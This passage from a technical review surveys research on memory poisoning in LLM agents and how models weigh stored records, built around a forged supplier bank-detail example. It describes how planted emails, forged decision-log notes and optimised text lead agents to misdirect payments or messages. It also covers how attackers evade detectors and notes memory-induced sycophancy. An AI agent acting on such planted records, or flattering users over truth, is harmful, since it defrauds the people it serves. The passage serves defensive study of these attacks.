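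A second source did work. When Kwon let three models look up Alice's clearance in a company directory, they decided every case correctly without escalating. This is the easiest version of the phone call to Northfield, since the directory took almost no effort to consult and was always right.

### Doubt that the model can still see

The write step removes signs of doubt, which matters mainly if models respond to those signs. Kwon tested whether they do by putting the false claim about Alice directly into the prompt in seven wordings, without a memory product. The figures are the percentage of requests each model wrongly granted.

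| Wording of the false record | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-4o-mini | Qwen 2.5 72B | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain statement | 81 | 81 | 81 | 81 | 81 |
| "A user states" | 81 | 47 | 79 | 81 | 81 |
| Credited to the "system of record" | 81 | 81 | 81 | 81 | 81 |
| "Probably" | 0 | 0 | 40 | 40 | 24 |
| "Rumor has it" | 0 | 0 | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| "A user thinks" | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
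| Recorded but never verified | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A model that always treated the record as true would score 81%, because the remaining requests were either within Alice's real clearance or above the false one. All five models scored 81% with the plain statement, and all five fell to zero or nearly zero with at least two of the hedged wordings. These models could already discount a record when its wording was hedged, so a write step that deletes the hedge removes evidence they would have used.

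Kwon concludes that models respond to the confidence of the wording and ignore the source. The table supports the claim about wording much better than the claim about the source. The plain statement had already produced the maximum number of wrong grants, so a claim of official authority could not produce more. The models also could not discover that the authority was forged, and a record that really came from the system of record would deserve belief. Attributing the statement to a user is a fairer test, and only Haiku discounted the statement substantially in that case. But the wording gave no reason to think this user was unreliable, so the test doesn't show how a model would treat a source it had reason to doubt.

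The kind of hedge mattered too. In a further test of ten wordings, the rate of wrong grants with "probably", "may" and "might" averaged 13% or less on all five models. With hearsay wordings, the averages ranged from 27% to 54%. "Reportedly" led to the most wrong grants, at the full 81% on four models and 68% on Llama. On GPT-5.4, a stronger model that Kwon added for comparison, the hearsay average was 5%, compared with 41% on GPT-5.4-mini.

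Kwon then read the reasons that models gave for granting access based on a record that said "reportedly". GPT-4o-mini and Llama mentioned the doubt in none of their 19 grants each, while Sonnet mentioned it in 18 of 19. Kwon found the mentions with a keyword search, and a model's stated reasons may not be its real ones. Taken at face value, though, the reasons suggest that GPT-4o-mini and Llama didn't register the doubt, while Sonnet registered it and still acted on evidence too weak for the stakes. Better wording in the record would not fix Sonnet's failure.

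A hedge that works in one task may also fail in another. In the budget task, describing the false figure as "probably around" the stated amount cut Haiku's wrong approvals from 38% to 5%, but Sonnet's only to 33%. All these scenarios are small and artificial, so the exact rates won't carry over to real products. When a confident false record lowered a user's clearance, the three models Kwon tested denied every legitimate request, so they were not simply inclined to say yes.

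None of this helps much with a forged notice from Northfield, because a fraudster has no reason to write "probably".

### Records that produce their own evidence

A bad record can shape an outcome that the agent then saves as a precedent. *Beyond Self-Reflection* (2026) calls one version of this the Self-Confirmation Trap. In its example, a travel agent is not allowed to use travel certificates to pay for changes to a reservation. It tries anyway, the system rejects the payment, and the agent concludes that it did the steps in the wrong order. It then stores advice to reorder the steps and try again, so the new record still recommends the forbidden payment. The paper proposes having a different model draw the lesson and saving it only if reviewers approve it unanimously.

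Deleting a bad lesson may not be enough, because the agent can derive it again from work the lesson influenced. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026) call this error reproduction in *More Memory, Worse Agents*. Their alternative keeps a history of what the agent did and what happened, and works out new guidance for each task instead of storing rules. Of the designs they compared, it had the highest overall success on held-out tasks and used the fewest model calls on average. A raw history also preserves evidence of where a claim came from, but it doesn't correct false claims, such as those in an email. A less drastic approach is to be selective about which experiences to add and delete. *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (2025) found that this raised performance by an average of 10 percentage points.

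Agents may also use too weak a test of success. Dash and colleagues describe agents that revise their own procedures and treat every step that ran without an error as validated. By that standard, every payment to a fraudster that went through would reinforce the procedure that led to it.

Karamchandani, Nagasubramaniam and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agent's Memories Are Not Its Own*, forged such precedents. One of their agents had to validate patient data before importing it into a medical database. They planted notes that resembled the agent's own decision log and recorded the validation as already done at an earlier stage. Later notes cited the earlier ones as a track record. The attack assumes someone who can write to the agent's memory, which is a much stronger capability than being able to send an email.

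An attack counted as successful only if the agent acted safely with an empty memory and took the attacker's chosen action with the forged one. On the medical task, the attack succeeded against GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B in every one of 50 trials. With GPT-4o-mini, it succeeded 52% of the time on question answering and 48% on online shopping. In those two tasks, the agent could also see search passages or product listings, and the researchers think this competing evidence protected it. The tasks differ in other ways, so comparing them can't isolate the cause, but the explanation fits Kwon's result on the company directory.

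The forged notes also carried metadata that named the agent as their source and marked them as verified, so a filter that relied on those labels accepted them. A defence that flagged entries inconsistent with the majority also failed, because the forged notes had become the majority. The researchers' own filter, SENTINEL, reduced the attack's success rate to 0% on the medical and shopping tasks and 6% on question answering, and it rejected none of 326 genuine notes. However, they had taken part of its list of suspicious phrases from the attack's own templates. In a preliminary test against an attacker who knew the patterns and paraphrased the notes, SENTINEL gave no significant protection.

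Stores can fill with errors without an attacker as well. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway*, gave models a store of ten records about an invented company, nine of them with the same wrong figure. At each step the system picked eight records at random, asked the model for the figure and added its answer to the store. If a store has *n* records, a share *f* of them false, and the model writes a false answer with probability *g*, then the expected share after the next step is

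*f*′ = (*nf* + *g*) / (*n* + 1)

The false share therefore tends to rise when the model repeats falsehoods more often than they occur in the store. Averages, however, obscure how much individual runs differed. After 150 steps, 79% of 220 runs on five small models had mostly false records, and only 3.6% had a false share between about 31% and 51%. In two runs of the same model, the first retrieval contained seven false records out of eight. The store ended 7% false in the run where the model then wrote the truth and 99% false in the run where it wrote the falsehood. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a much larger model, ended with a mostly false store in all 20 of its runs.

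Correction helped most when it came early, because one true record changes the false share more in a small store. With *g* set to zero in the formula, adding one verified true record lowers a 90% false share to 82% in a store of ten, but only to 89.4% in a store of 150. When the researchers added 15 true records at the start, 20% of runs ended mostly false, compared with 40% when they added them at the end and 47% when they added none. Admitting only answers that agreed with the majority made matters worse once the majority was false, because it kept out corrections. Marking where records came from helped only when the mark was correlated with truth.

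The store in this experiment could not delete or overwrite records. When it began 10% false, replacing random selection with a search by similarity cut the share of runs that ended mostly false from 53% to 3%. When it began 90% false, every run ended mostly false. Models also resisted false records better when they already knew the answer. With real capital cities, they copied a unanimous falsehood 71% of the time for the facts they knew least well and 41% of the time for those they knew best. Models are therefore poorly placed to resist a false record of a supplier's account number, which no model learns in training.

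### Training the write step to copy faithfully

One response to the information lost in rewriting is to train the model that rewrites the records. In *TRUSTMEM*, Yang, Paul and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, which reads a long text in chunks and writes, revises or deletes records after each one. A second LLM, the verifier, judges every update on coverage (the memory keeps the important information in the new chunk), preservation (valid older records survive) and faithfulness (the new chunk or the existing memory supports whatever the model wrote).

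The training uses reinforcement learning, in which a model tries several outputs and learns to favour those with higher rewards. The reward for each update is

*R* = *R*_task + *R*_act + 0.1 *R*_ver + 0.1 *R*_type + 0.05 *R*_eff

Here *R*_task measures how well questions can be answered from the final memory, *R*_act measures whether the software can carry out the edits, and *R*_ver is the verifier's score. The last two terms reward specific content and a compact memory. The researchers also compare alternative updates to the same memory and train the model to prefer the update the verifier scored highest over the one it scored lowest. This helps because the final answer alone doesn't show which of many updates caused a mistake.

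TRUSTMEM averaged 65.7 on MemoryAgentBench, a test of how useful a memory is, against 59.2 for the best earlier system. On HaluMem, which tests the memory operations themselves, it scored 69.5 for extracting facts, against a previous best of 57.3. Removing the verifier's reward lowered the overall score on the validation set from 66.3 to 58.7. On that set, GPT-4o-mini as judge found omissions in 8.08% of updates, corrupted facts in 0.14% and invented ones in 0.01%. But on HaluMem, the system still missed 43% of the facts it should have extracted and 49% of the required updates.

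Some of the improvement concerns where the recorded information came from. One input consisted of sample commands for a classification exercise, such as adding an email address to a contact list. An earlier system, MemAgent, recorded that the user had done these things, while TRUSTMEM recorded them as examples.

The verifier compares the record with its source text and with what was already in memory, but it can't check any of these against the outside world. If a forged email announces Northfield's new account, a record that copies the supplier's name and account number correctly would count as faithful, and leaving it out would count against coverage. A false record already in memory could also serve as support for a new one. This kind of training would therefore teach a model to save the forgery accurately. To be useful in the Northfield case, the record would also have to include the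 sender's address and note that the news came by email and that nobody had phoned to confirm it. Those details wouldn't show whether the email was genuine, but they would let the agent use the 1% estimate for emailed notices, and on a $1,000 invoice it would then phone to confirm.

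## How much weight models give to retrieved records

A stored record may note that Northfield's new account number came from an email and that nobody has phoned to confirm it. This note helps only if the model takes it into account when the record appears in the prompt beside the owner's request. To measure how much models rely on retrieved records, some researchers plant a false record and count how often the agent acts on it. Others give a model conflicting records and change one feature at a time, such as a record's date or its source's past reliability.

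### From retrieval to action

MemoryDojo, the benchmark by Yang and colleagues that supplied the invoice example, follows one piece of planted text through each of 155 trajectories, which are sequences of 3 to 60 tasks in office work, travel, banking or the chat tool Slack. The agent reads the planted text in a tool result, usually in the first session. The text serves a fixed aim, such as sending $10 to a certain account or recommending a certain hotel, and the attacker does nothing more after planting it. The agent then does ordinary tasks, each with a fresh context window, so the text can affect them only through memory.

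Of the benchmark's figures, later-task reach given retrieval is the closest to a measure of trust:

reach given retrieval = (share of later tasks on which the agent pursued the attacker's aim) / (share of later tasks for which memory returned the planted content)

The share of tasks on which a model pursues an attacker's aim also falls when the memory system fails to save or find the planted text, which has nothing to do with how the model judges it. For example, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna pursued the attacker's aim on 21% of later tasks with the memory system A-MEM, against 8% with Graphiti. But A-MEM returned the planted text on 90% of the later tasks and Graphiti on 33%. When the text was in its context, Luna acted on it 23% of the time with either system.

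The table gives this rate for Luna in four settings. For the optimised text, a stronger model, GPT-5.6 Sol, rewrote it over several rounds and kept the version that most often influenced later tasks in a separate practice environment. In the long-history setting, the memory already held about 48 harmless conversations when the tasks began.

| Memory system | One domain, unoptimised text | One domain, optimised text | Mixed domains | Mixed domains, long history |
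|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 23% | 47% | 12% | 12% |
| Graphiti | 23% | 30% | 21% | 29% |
| Letta | 24% | 64% | 26% | 0% |
| Mem0 | 14% | 29% | 17% | 13% |
| Memora | 24% | 32% | 11% | 12% |

Rewording the planted content had a large effect on behaviour even where retrieval hardly changed. Letta returned the content for 65% of later tasks before optimisation and 72% after it, while the rate at which Luna acted on it rose from 24% to 64%. Some of this increase may come from where Letta put the text, because Letta keeps certain records always in the model's context.

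A long history mainly made the planted content harder to find. A-MEM's retrieval rate fell from 70% to 38% and Memora's from 74% to 44%, but Luna acted on what they retrieved about as often as before. The extreme values in the last column are based on few cases. By the benchmark's task counts, Graphiti's 29% is about 40 of 138 retrievals, and Letta's 0% is none of about 206. Low rates per task can also add up over a run. With Memora and a long history, Luna pursued the attacker's aim on 5% of later tasks, but did so at least once in 45% of runs.

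Luna followed the unoptimised text almost as often when it was retrieved from memory (14% to 24% of runs) as when Luna first read it in a tool result (21% to 25%). GPT-5.4 mini followed the optimised text in 48% to 72% of runs on first reading, far more often than Luna, but acted on retrieved text less often than Luna with four of the five memory systems. Sol had optimised the text against Luna, which may explain part of this. Still, how often a model follows an injection on first reading seems to be a poor guide to how often it will act on the same content retrieved from memory.

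How often a model acts on retrieved content also depends on the memory system. GPT-5.4 mini did so 50% of the time with Memora and less than 1% of the time with Graphiti. Memora can return the original episode along with a fact, whereas Graphiti returns short statements about how things are related, which may leave out the episode's instructions to the agent.

### Doubt or irrelevance

Zang, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Transferable End-to-End Optimization for Indirect Long-Term Memory Poisoning in LLM Agents* that an agent may ignore a retrieved record, reject it as irrelevant or inconsistent, or give priority to other evidence. Only some of these reactions involve judging whether the record is true. If Luna acts on a retrieved text 24% of the time, it may therefore not have doubted the text in all of the other 76%.

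In a rough comparison from the mixed-domain runs, Luna acted on the retrieved content 27% to 66% of the time, depending on the memory system, when a later task came from the same domain as the planted text. On tasks from other domains, it did so 0% to 12% of the time. A false note about bank transfers is just as credible when the user asks about car rental, so most of that drop probably reflects relevance, or Luna having no transfer to make. An agent that ignores a bad record only because the user asked about something else has not discounted it, and may well act on it the next time it pays a bill.

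The measure has other limits. Yang and colleagues count planted text as retrieved even if only a fragment of its meaning survived, which lowers the rate because a model can't carry out an instruction that the memory system has mangled. An agent might also recommend the attacker's hotel for reasons unrelated to the planted text, which raises the rate, although a $10 transfer to a stranger is unlikely to happen by chance. Much of the planted text contains instructions, so the rate doesn't separate obeying the text from believing it. And since all the planted text is bad, reach measures only over-trust. Any harm from ignoring good records would appear in the benchmark's separate checks on ordinary tasks and recall.

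Repetition may have contributed to the higher rates. Before optimisation, 18% to 40% of the retrievals that contained planted content included a copy written in a later session, compared with 37% to 63% after optimisation. Yang and colleagues suggest that several records with the same content can make an instruction look like an established requirement. The higher rates could also have increased the repetition, since an agent that acts on the text then writes new records about what it did.

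### When the request matches the planted record

Torres, Shrestha and Misra (2026), in *When Agents Remember Too Much*, sent emails and calendar invitations to simulated office assistants whose memories already held a working week of messages and meetings. Each planted text targeted one kind of request, which the researchers then had the user make. This largely ruled out irrelevance as the reason when an assistant didn't act on the planted text. In one example, an email claims that a colleague's address has changed. The assistant saves the claim and, when the user later asks it to write to the colleague, sends the message to the attacker. This is the same as the Northfield case, except that the false detail is an address instead of an account number.

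Across five memory agents and four models, the agents saved about 98% of the planted texts and acted on them about 60% of the time. The models were Llama 3.1 8B, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-5.4 mini and DeepSeek V4 Flash, all small or fairly old, so a current flagship model might do better. The 60% figure also can't be compared directly with MemoryDojo's rates, which cover every later task for which memory returned the planted content. But the 60% figure is closer to what a firm's owner would want to know, because a false bank record for a supplier causes harm when someone asks the agent to pay that supplier.

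These figures come mainly from texts that stated a false fact or made a polite request. Torres and colleagues also tried versions that gave orders, and neither style was consistently more effective. The clearest difference was that polite descriptions worked much less often than orders when the attacker wanted the agent to exceed the user's limits, for example by sending an email without the required review. This fits the distinction between authority and credence, since an agent needs permission to skip a review but only has to believe a new address is right to use it.

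How a memory system presents its records may also affect how much weight models give them. ExpeL, which stores past tasks as examples, had the lowest rates, 28% to 63% depending on the model. Torres and colleagues think it treats a record as an example of what happened before rather than as an authoritative fact. However, ExpeL was not sceptical in general, since it followed an ordinary prompt injection 92% of the time, while most of the other agents almost never did.

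### Old records and newer evidence

Outdated records can be used to test models without an attacker. For each outdated record in STALE, Chao and colleagues ask directly whether the old fact still holds, make a neutral request whose answer depends on the change, and make a request that assumes the old fact is still true. For the cyclist with the broken leg, the neutral request is for a week's commuting plan.

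In the table, the first number in each pair is accuracy when both remarks concern the same thing, such as living in Seattle and then setting up utilities for a flat in Portland. The second is accuracy when the model has to infer the conflict, as in the example of the leg and the bicycle. The three models at the top read the whole conversation history. LightMem and CUPMem are memory systems that used GPT-4o-mini to write their answers.

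| System | Direct question | Neutral request | Request assuming the old fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 92% / 69% | 71% / 55% | 30% / 14% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76% / 42% | 39% / 23% | 4% / 3.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 35% / 9% | 29% / 17% | 2% / 2% |
| LightMem | 52.5% / 21.5% | 23.5% / 7.5% | 1% / 0.5% |
| CUPMem | 91% / 89% | 32% / 43% | 78% / 75% |

Gemini and Qwen often identified outdated records when asked, but they used that information much less when planning. Qwen's accuracy on same-subject conflicts fell from 76% to 39%.

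The results in the last column should be read more cautiously, because a user who breaks a leg and later says that they ride every day has given newer evidence that they ride. A good assistant would mention the leg, but it is reasonable to defer somewhat to the user. The neutral request contains no such claim, and Gemini still failed on 29% of the same-subject conflicts and 45% of the inferred ones.

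STALE also shows models neglecting a good record, the newer remark. On neutral requests, LightMem retrieved the new evidence in 68% of cases, but the answer was still wrong in 79% of those. Part of the problem arose when LightMem saved the new remark. It found the old record among the closest matches in about 60% of cases, but flagged only 3.3% of those old records for an update. GPT-4o-mini then had both versions in its context, with nothing to mark the old one as superseded. It is a weak model by current standards, so a better one might have worked out which version to use.

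CUPMem, the researchers' prototype, checks whether each older record still holds when it writes to memory, and marks those that don't. With the same GPT-4o-mini, it raised overall accuracy from 8.7% to 68.0%. It did far better than Gemini at rejecting outdated assumptions but worse on neutral requests. The researchers tested it on their own benchmark, which gives it an advantage, but the size of the gain suggests that even a weak model will discount an old record if the system marks it as outdated.

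*StaleBench* (Murshed, 2026) measures how an old record affects an answer when the current one is also present. The test uses 468 facts that changed between 2010 and 2020, such as which team a cyclist rides for. It compares two variants of a memory system that ranked the same statement first for every question. One filled the rest of the context with other stored records, including older versions of the fact, while the other had deleted those versions. Including the older versions lowered Qwen2.5 14B's accuracy from 98% to 33% and GLM-4.6's from 98% to 68%.

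Showing the year of each statement almost eliminated the difference. Qwen was then 98% accurate with or without the older versions, and GLM was 96% accurate with them and 97% without. So the models could discount an outdated record, but the undated text had given them no reason to prefer either version. Some memory products don't give models this information. Mem0 returned no date of validity in the releases Murshed tested, and Graphiti marked superseded facts but ignored the marks in its default search. Using the marks raised Qwen's accuracy from 59% to 89% on a sample of 150 facts.

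Without dates, the order of the records strongly affected accuracy. Sorting the search results with the newest first put the current statement at the top for 93% of questions instead of 46%, but Qwen's accuracy fell from 56% to 33%. When Murshed reversed the order of the same records, sorting instead raised Qwen's accuracy by 14 points. Qwen apparently gave more weight to records nearer the end of the list. GLM gained about 7 points from the original sorting, so the best position may depend on the model.

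Dates only help with honest records, because a model that prefers the latest version would choose a forged notice over Northfield's genuine account number.

### Records that should not affect the answer

A model can also give too much weight to a record that is true, current and about the user. Researchers call this over-personalization. Hannoon, Zhao and colleagues (2026) study two forms of it in *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory*. In leakage, a record about one part of the user's life affects an answer about another. In memory-induced sycophancy, a stored belief makes the model more likely to agree with the user than to answer truthfully.

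In the sycophancy case, an accurate origin label is not enough. Suppose an agent retrieves a record that the user thinks a certain supplement cures colds. The agent can be almost certain that the user believes this, but the belief is very weak evidence that the supplement works. If the agent changes its medical answer because of the record, it has confused confidence that the user holds the belief with confidence that the belief is true.

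*OP-Bench* (2026) examines why models overuse retrieved records. It reports that memory systems retrieved records even when none were relevant, and that models assigned more attention to the retrieved text than to the user's question, after adjusting for length. Attention here is a set of numbers inside the model that govern how it draws on each part of its input. High attention to a record is only weak evidence that the record influenced the answer, because a model may attend to a record and then reject it.

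Changing how records are laid out can reduce the effect. Hannoon and colleagues tested seven models with records grouped by domain instead of listed together, without changing their content, and their best format reduced leakage by 8.8% on average. The gain is modest and concerns relevance. Grouping would not help a model spot forged bank details for Northfield, because they would be in the right group for a payment, just as genuine ones would.

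The right amount of personal detail in an answer is also partly a matter of taste, so *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) asks users to compare responses that use memory in different ways instead of assuming a fixed rule. This makes sense for a restaurant recommendation, but users' preferences about a bank transfer could teach a model something useful about trust only if the users knew which record was false.

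### What models learned and what they read

Research on how language models treat conflicting information began before agents had long-term memories. In a knowledge conflict, a model reads a claim that contradicts what it learned in training, such as a passage stating that London is the capital of France. *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It* (2026) traces early evidence to Longpre and colleagues, who found in 2021 that models often kept to memorized facts when the context contradicted them. Later work found that whether they did so depended partly on how prominent the subject was in the training data and how the passage expressed belief.

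By 2024, Xie and colleagues' *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth* had found that models favour passages that agree with what they already know and tend to follow the majority when passages disagree. Murshed summarises a group of studies, including Wu and colleagues' ClashEval, as showing that models resolve conflicting evidence unreliably.

The models in these studies are old, and most records, like Northfield's account number, concern things no model learned in training. A model can judge those records only by the other evidence in the context and any information they give about their source.

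### Whether the source makes a difference

In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) used invented people, places and organizations to isolate the effect of a source. They tested 13 open models from the Qwen2.5, OLMo 2, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 families. They gave each model two tables that disagreed about a single detail, such as a person's nationality, and recorded the probability of each answer. They then attributed each table to an invented source and measured how much the probabilities changed.

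All 13 models favoured a claim with a named source over one without. Eleven preferred institutions (government agencies and newspapers) to individuals (named people and social media users). Newspapers with a larger circulation and accounts with more followers also had more influence. Since the sources were invented, the models couldn't have known anything about them and must have relied on what kind of source each appeared to be. That is a sensible starting point when the label is honest, but a forger can easily put a government agency's name on a false claim.

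Simply repeating a claim from a less credible source could reverse these preferences. This is a serious weakness for an agent's memory because one email can lead to several records.

The sources in that study had names but no history of being right or wrong. Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026), in *What Counts as Evidence?*, supply one. In each scenario of their reliability test, source 1 supports answer A, source 2 supports answer B, and the prompt states how often each source's earlier reports proved correct. The researchers exchange the two track records, leave everything else unchanged, and calculate

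Δ = P(B | source 2 has the better record) − P(B | source 1 has the better record)

A model that always sides with the source with the better track record scores 100 points, and one that ignores track records scores zero. In a separate request, the researchers ask the model which source has been more reliable. They also vary whether the reports rest on independent evidence, when the events happened, and the order in which the prompt presents them. The table shows seven of the 13 models.

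| Model | Identifies the more reliable source | Effect of track record (points) | Effect of independence (points) | Effect of event time (points) | Effect of order in prompt (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 100% | 100 | 0.7 | 99.8 | −0.2 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 100% | 88.3 | 26.9 | 87.0 | 1.0 |
| Grok 4.3 | 100% | 73.0 | 18.3 | 58.0 | 5.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 98.8% | 33.0 | 55.0 | 25.3 | −2.3 |
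| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 6.3 | 70.2 | 68.2 | −13.8 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 99.5% | 0.0 | 0.4 | 44.2 | −8.2 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 99.2% | 0.7 | 8.7 | 52.3 | −43.7 |

Every model in the table could almost always identify the more reliable source. GPT-6 Sol then followed that source every time, while the Qwen models made nearly the same choices whichever source had the better record. Zhang and colleagues don't mark these choices right or wrong, because the evidence doesn't settle which source is correct. But if two sources differ only in their track records, the more reliable one is more likely to be right, and it is hard to see a good reason for a model to ignore that difference.

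GPT-5.4's choices barely depended on track records but depended heavily on whether reports had separate origins. Giving weight to separate origins is sensible when a memory store is full of copies. Independence had almost no effect on GPT-6 Sol's choices, but this may be less of a weakness than it looks, because track records could already have decided almost all its choices in that part of the test. Qwen3.5-27B's choices depended most on the order of the text, which is normally not evidence.

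When the prompt included a trusted check of the disputed fact, all seven models answered correctly about 97% of the time or more. With this outside check, as with Kwon's company directory, differences in how the models weigh sources hardly affected their accuracy.

Better prompts also changed how much weight models gave to reliability. Restating the relevant facts made the choices of two 27-billion-parameter Qwen models more sensitive to reliability. Adding an explicit principle for weighing evidence increased the effect by 39 and 47 points compared with giving them the same evidence as a structured list. A 9-billion-parameter Qwen model showed no comparable change. The larger models already had the facts about each source and could identify the better one, but without the added prompting they tended not to use that knowledge when choosing. This is encouraging because training could make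 the tendency to use it permanent.

However, these prompts state how often a source has been right and which reports share an origin, information that agents' memories usually lack. The Northfield record contains a supplier's name and an account number but names no source, so even GPT-6 Sol cannot weigh it by its source's track record.

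## Why an ordinary-looking record is hard to discount

A stored record might contain the sentence "Northfield Paper has changed banks," followed by an account number. The text would be identical whether the account belonged to Northfield or to a fraudster, so a rule that uses only the text must give the same answer in both cases. This applies to the best model available as well as to a list of banned phrases, and to probabilities as well as to yes-or-no answers. More training can change how a model responds to a text, but it can't make the model respond differently depending on whether that text is true.

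The agent can phone to check every change of bank instead of believing the sentence, and the arithmetic justifies a call for a $50,000 payment anyway. But it can't call only about forged notices when genuine ones have the same wording.

In practice, bad records and good ones usually differ a little. Let *P*_bad(*t*) be the probability of the text *t* among bad records and *P*_good(*t*) its probability among good ones. For any rule that reads only the text,

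detection rate − false alarm rate ≤ ½ Σ |*P*_bad(*t*) − *P*_good(*t*)|

The detection rate is the share of bad records that the rule flags, and the false alarm rate is the share of good records that it flags. The sum runs over all possible texts. The right-hand side is 0 if bad and good records have the same mix of wordings, and 1 if no wording occurs in both groups. A better detector gets closer to this limit, but attackers can push the limit towards zero by imitating genuine notices.

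*Utility Under Attack* (Karunanidhi, 2026) tested plain false statements on Aegis, a memory product from the author's own company. For each of 120 questions about long chat histories, a model wrote three short, ordinary exchanges that gave a wrong answer. In one case, the user had 20 Spotify playlists and the planted exchange put the number at 15. The 360 false records made up 1.2% of the memory. Aegis screens everything before saving it, but it accepted all of them. Accuracy on the questions fell from 85% to 30%.

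The same screening had flagged 83.2% of a standard set of prompt injections, along with 3.5% of harmless texts that contained suspicious-looking words. Those figures overstate its strength, because a component that searches for passwords and keys could account for 62 of the 83 percentage points. Aegis can also flag a text without refusing it, so the two results are not quite comparable. Still, a record that gives the wrong number of playlists contains nothing for a screener to flag. The drop in accuracy is probably larger than stray false records would cause, because the attacker knew the questions and reused their wording. As a result, a planted record came first in the search results for every question, where a stray false record would rarely appear.

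Sharma (2026), in *SMSR*, states a theorem that no filter judging only the content of retrieved records can guarantee safety against an attacker who adapts to it. In the proof, the attacker writes a fluent, relevant text that contains a false claim and passes any threshold the filter applies. The proof is convincing for filters that score a text and compare the score with a threshold. It doesn't cover a filter that rejects every record, which would guarantee safety but be useless. The claim about identical texts is more modest and doesn't have this gap.

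### What could break the tie

The agent needs information from outside the sentence to tell the two situations apart. The record's origin can help, because emailed bank notices are more likely to be false than those the owner passes on. But it can't separate a genuine email from a forged one, since both have the same label. The system itself also has to record the origin, because a forger can easily write that the owner has confirmed the change.

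Other records may also help, though the old account number is only weak evidence. Torres and colleagues point out that one defence, A-MemGuard, looks for consensus among the lines of reasoning that different records support, but that stores of plain facts contain no such reasoning.

The most direct way to settle the matter is an outside check, such as the phone call to Northfield. *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (Louck, 2026) proposes letting an agent act on an untrusted claim only if two independent trusted sources support it or the user gives new authorization for that particular action. An internal supplier registry and a confirmation from the bank would count as two sources, but two copies of one web page would not. An exhaustive computer search of a small model, with three memory items and at most two sessions, found no violation of this rule, while rules that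 relied on content or on its apparent derivation failed. The result depends on the system recording origins correctly.

Confident wording and extra copies don't help verify a record, because a forger can easily produce both. A cryptographic signature shows that an authorized component wrote the record, but not that the content is true, as *Proof-of-Execution Memory* (2026) notes. Logs of the agent's actions have a similar weakness. An agent that reads a planted record and then sends a message leaves the same trace as one that reads a useful record and then sends one. *Retrieval Observability Bounds on Provenance Detection for Agent Memory Poisoning* (2026) tested a detector based on such logs across 13 models and found false alarm rates from 24.7% to 57.6%.

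### Detectors on MPBench

Dash and colleagues tested how well existing defences detect memory poisoning. Their benchmark, MPBench, has 3,240 attack cases and 2,997 benign ones in seven areas of work, such as email, calendars and web browsing. Each attack case hides text in something the agent reads during a task. In 1,800 cases, called strong-signal attacks, the text contains a recognizable clue, such as a command to remember something or a claim repeated several times. The other 1,440, called weak-signal attacks, contain no such clue and read like a company policy, an account of an earlier task or a routine series of steps.

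The researchers ran four prompt injection detectors on the incoming text, then retrained or adapted three to detect memory poisoning. The table shows the share of each kind of text that the detectors flagged.

| Detector | Strong-signal attacks | Weak-signal attacks | Benign texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 51.7% | 18.3% | 0.3% |
| PIGuard, retrained | 48.3% | 46.7% | 5.3% |
| DataFilter | 28.9% | 10.7% | 53.3% |
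| CommandSans | 68.3% | 28.3% | 45.0% |
| CommandSans, retrained | 72.8% | 43.3% | 8.7% |
| PromptArmor | 84.4% | 42.5% | 1.0% |
| PromptArmor, adapted | 74.5% | 42.3% | 2.7% |

PromptArmor, which uses a 70-billion-parameter model as its guard, was the best of the four before retraining, but it caught weak-signal attacks at only half the rate of strong-signal ones. Retraining raised PIGuard's detection rate over all attacks from 38% to 48% and CommandSans's from 52% to 61%, but PromptArmor's fell from 68% to 62%.

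Retraining made PIGuard considerably better at detecting weak-signal attacks but also caused more false alarms. All three adapted detectors scored between 42% and 47% on these attacks, although PIGuard is about 800 times smaller than PromptArmor's guard model. PromptArmor's original percentages fit a sample of 180 strong-signal and 120 weak-signal attacks, and if the sample was that size, differences of a few points mean little. The scores may be similar because a little under half of the weak-signal texts contained something a detector could learn to notice.

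The attack texts can't all have been indistinguishable from benign text. By the inequality above, a detector can flag 42.5% of attacks and 1% of benign texts only if the two groups differ in wording. One published example is a document that tells staff to re-enter their credentials at an unfamiliar web address, which a careful reader might well question. A language model wrote the attack texts from templates, so a retrained detector may have learned some patterns in that model's writing. A human forger who copied a real bank notice would leave fewer differences for a detector to find.

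### One bad record in a thousand

Suppose one record in 1,000 is bad (an invented figure) and a filter has PromptArmor's original rates, flagging 42.5% of bad records and 1% of good ones. Among 100,000 records, 100 are bad. The filter flags about 42 of these and 999 good ones, so only about 4% of flagged records are bad. Of the roughly 99,000 records that pass, about 58 are bad, so passing the filter lowers the chance that a record is bad from 0.1% to about 0.06%.

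A system that deleted every record the filter flagged would lose more than 20 good records for each bad one it removed, so it would do better to treat a flag as a reason to check. A flag is still strong evidence, because by Bayes' rule it multiplies the odds that a record is bad by 42.5. A pass is weak evidence, since it lowers those odds only to 0.58 times their previous value.

The filter's usefulness depends on the size of the payment. If a phone call costs $5 and the possible loss is $50,000, the expected loss on a record that has passed the filter is still about $29, so the agent should call regardless of the filter's result. If the risk starts at 1%, as assumed earlier for emailed bank notices, it is still 0.58% after the record passes, and the expected loss is about $290.

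For a $1,000 invoice, the filter does change the decision. At a 0.1% risk, an agent without the filter should pay without phoning, at an average loss of $1 per record. If it has the filter and phones only about flagged records, the calls cost about 5 cents per record on average and missed forgeries cost about 58 cents. The filter changes the decision for losses between about $120 and $8,600. Below that range the agent should pay even if the record is flagged, and above it the agent should phone even if the record passes.

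These calculations overstate the filter's performance, because Dash and colleagues measured its rates on incoming text and the agent has to judge a stored record. The write step may leave out clues that were in the original email, such as an odd web address. The 1% false alarm rate is also an average over many kinds of benign text. If PromptArmor is more likely to flag text about bank accounts, it will flag genuine notices more than 1% of the time, and a flag on a notice from Northfield will be weaker evidence that the notice is fake.

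### Saving less, and checking before saving

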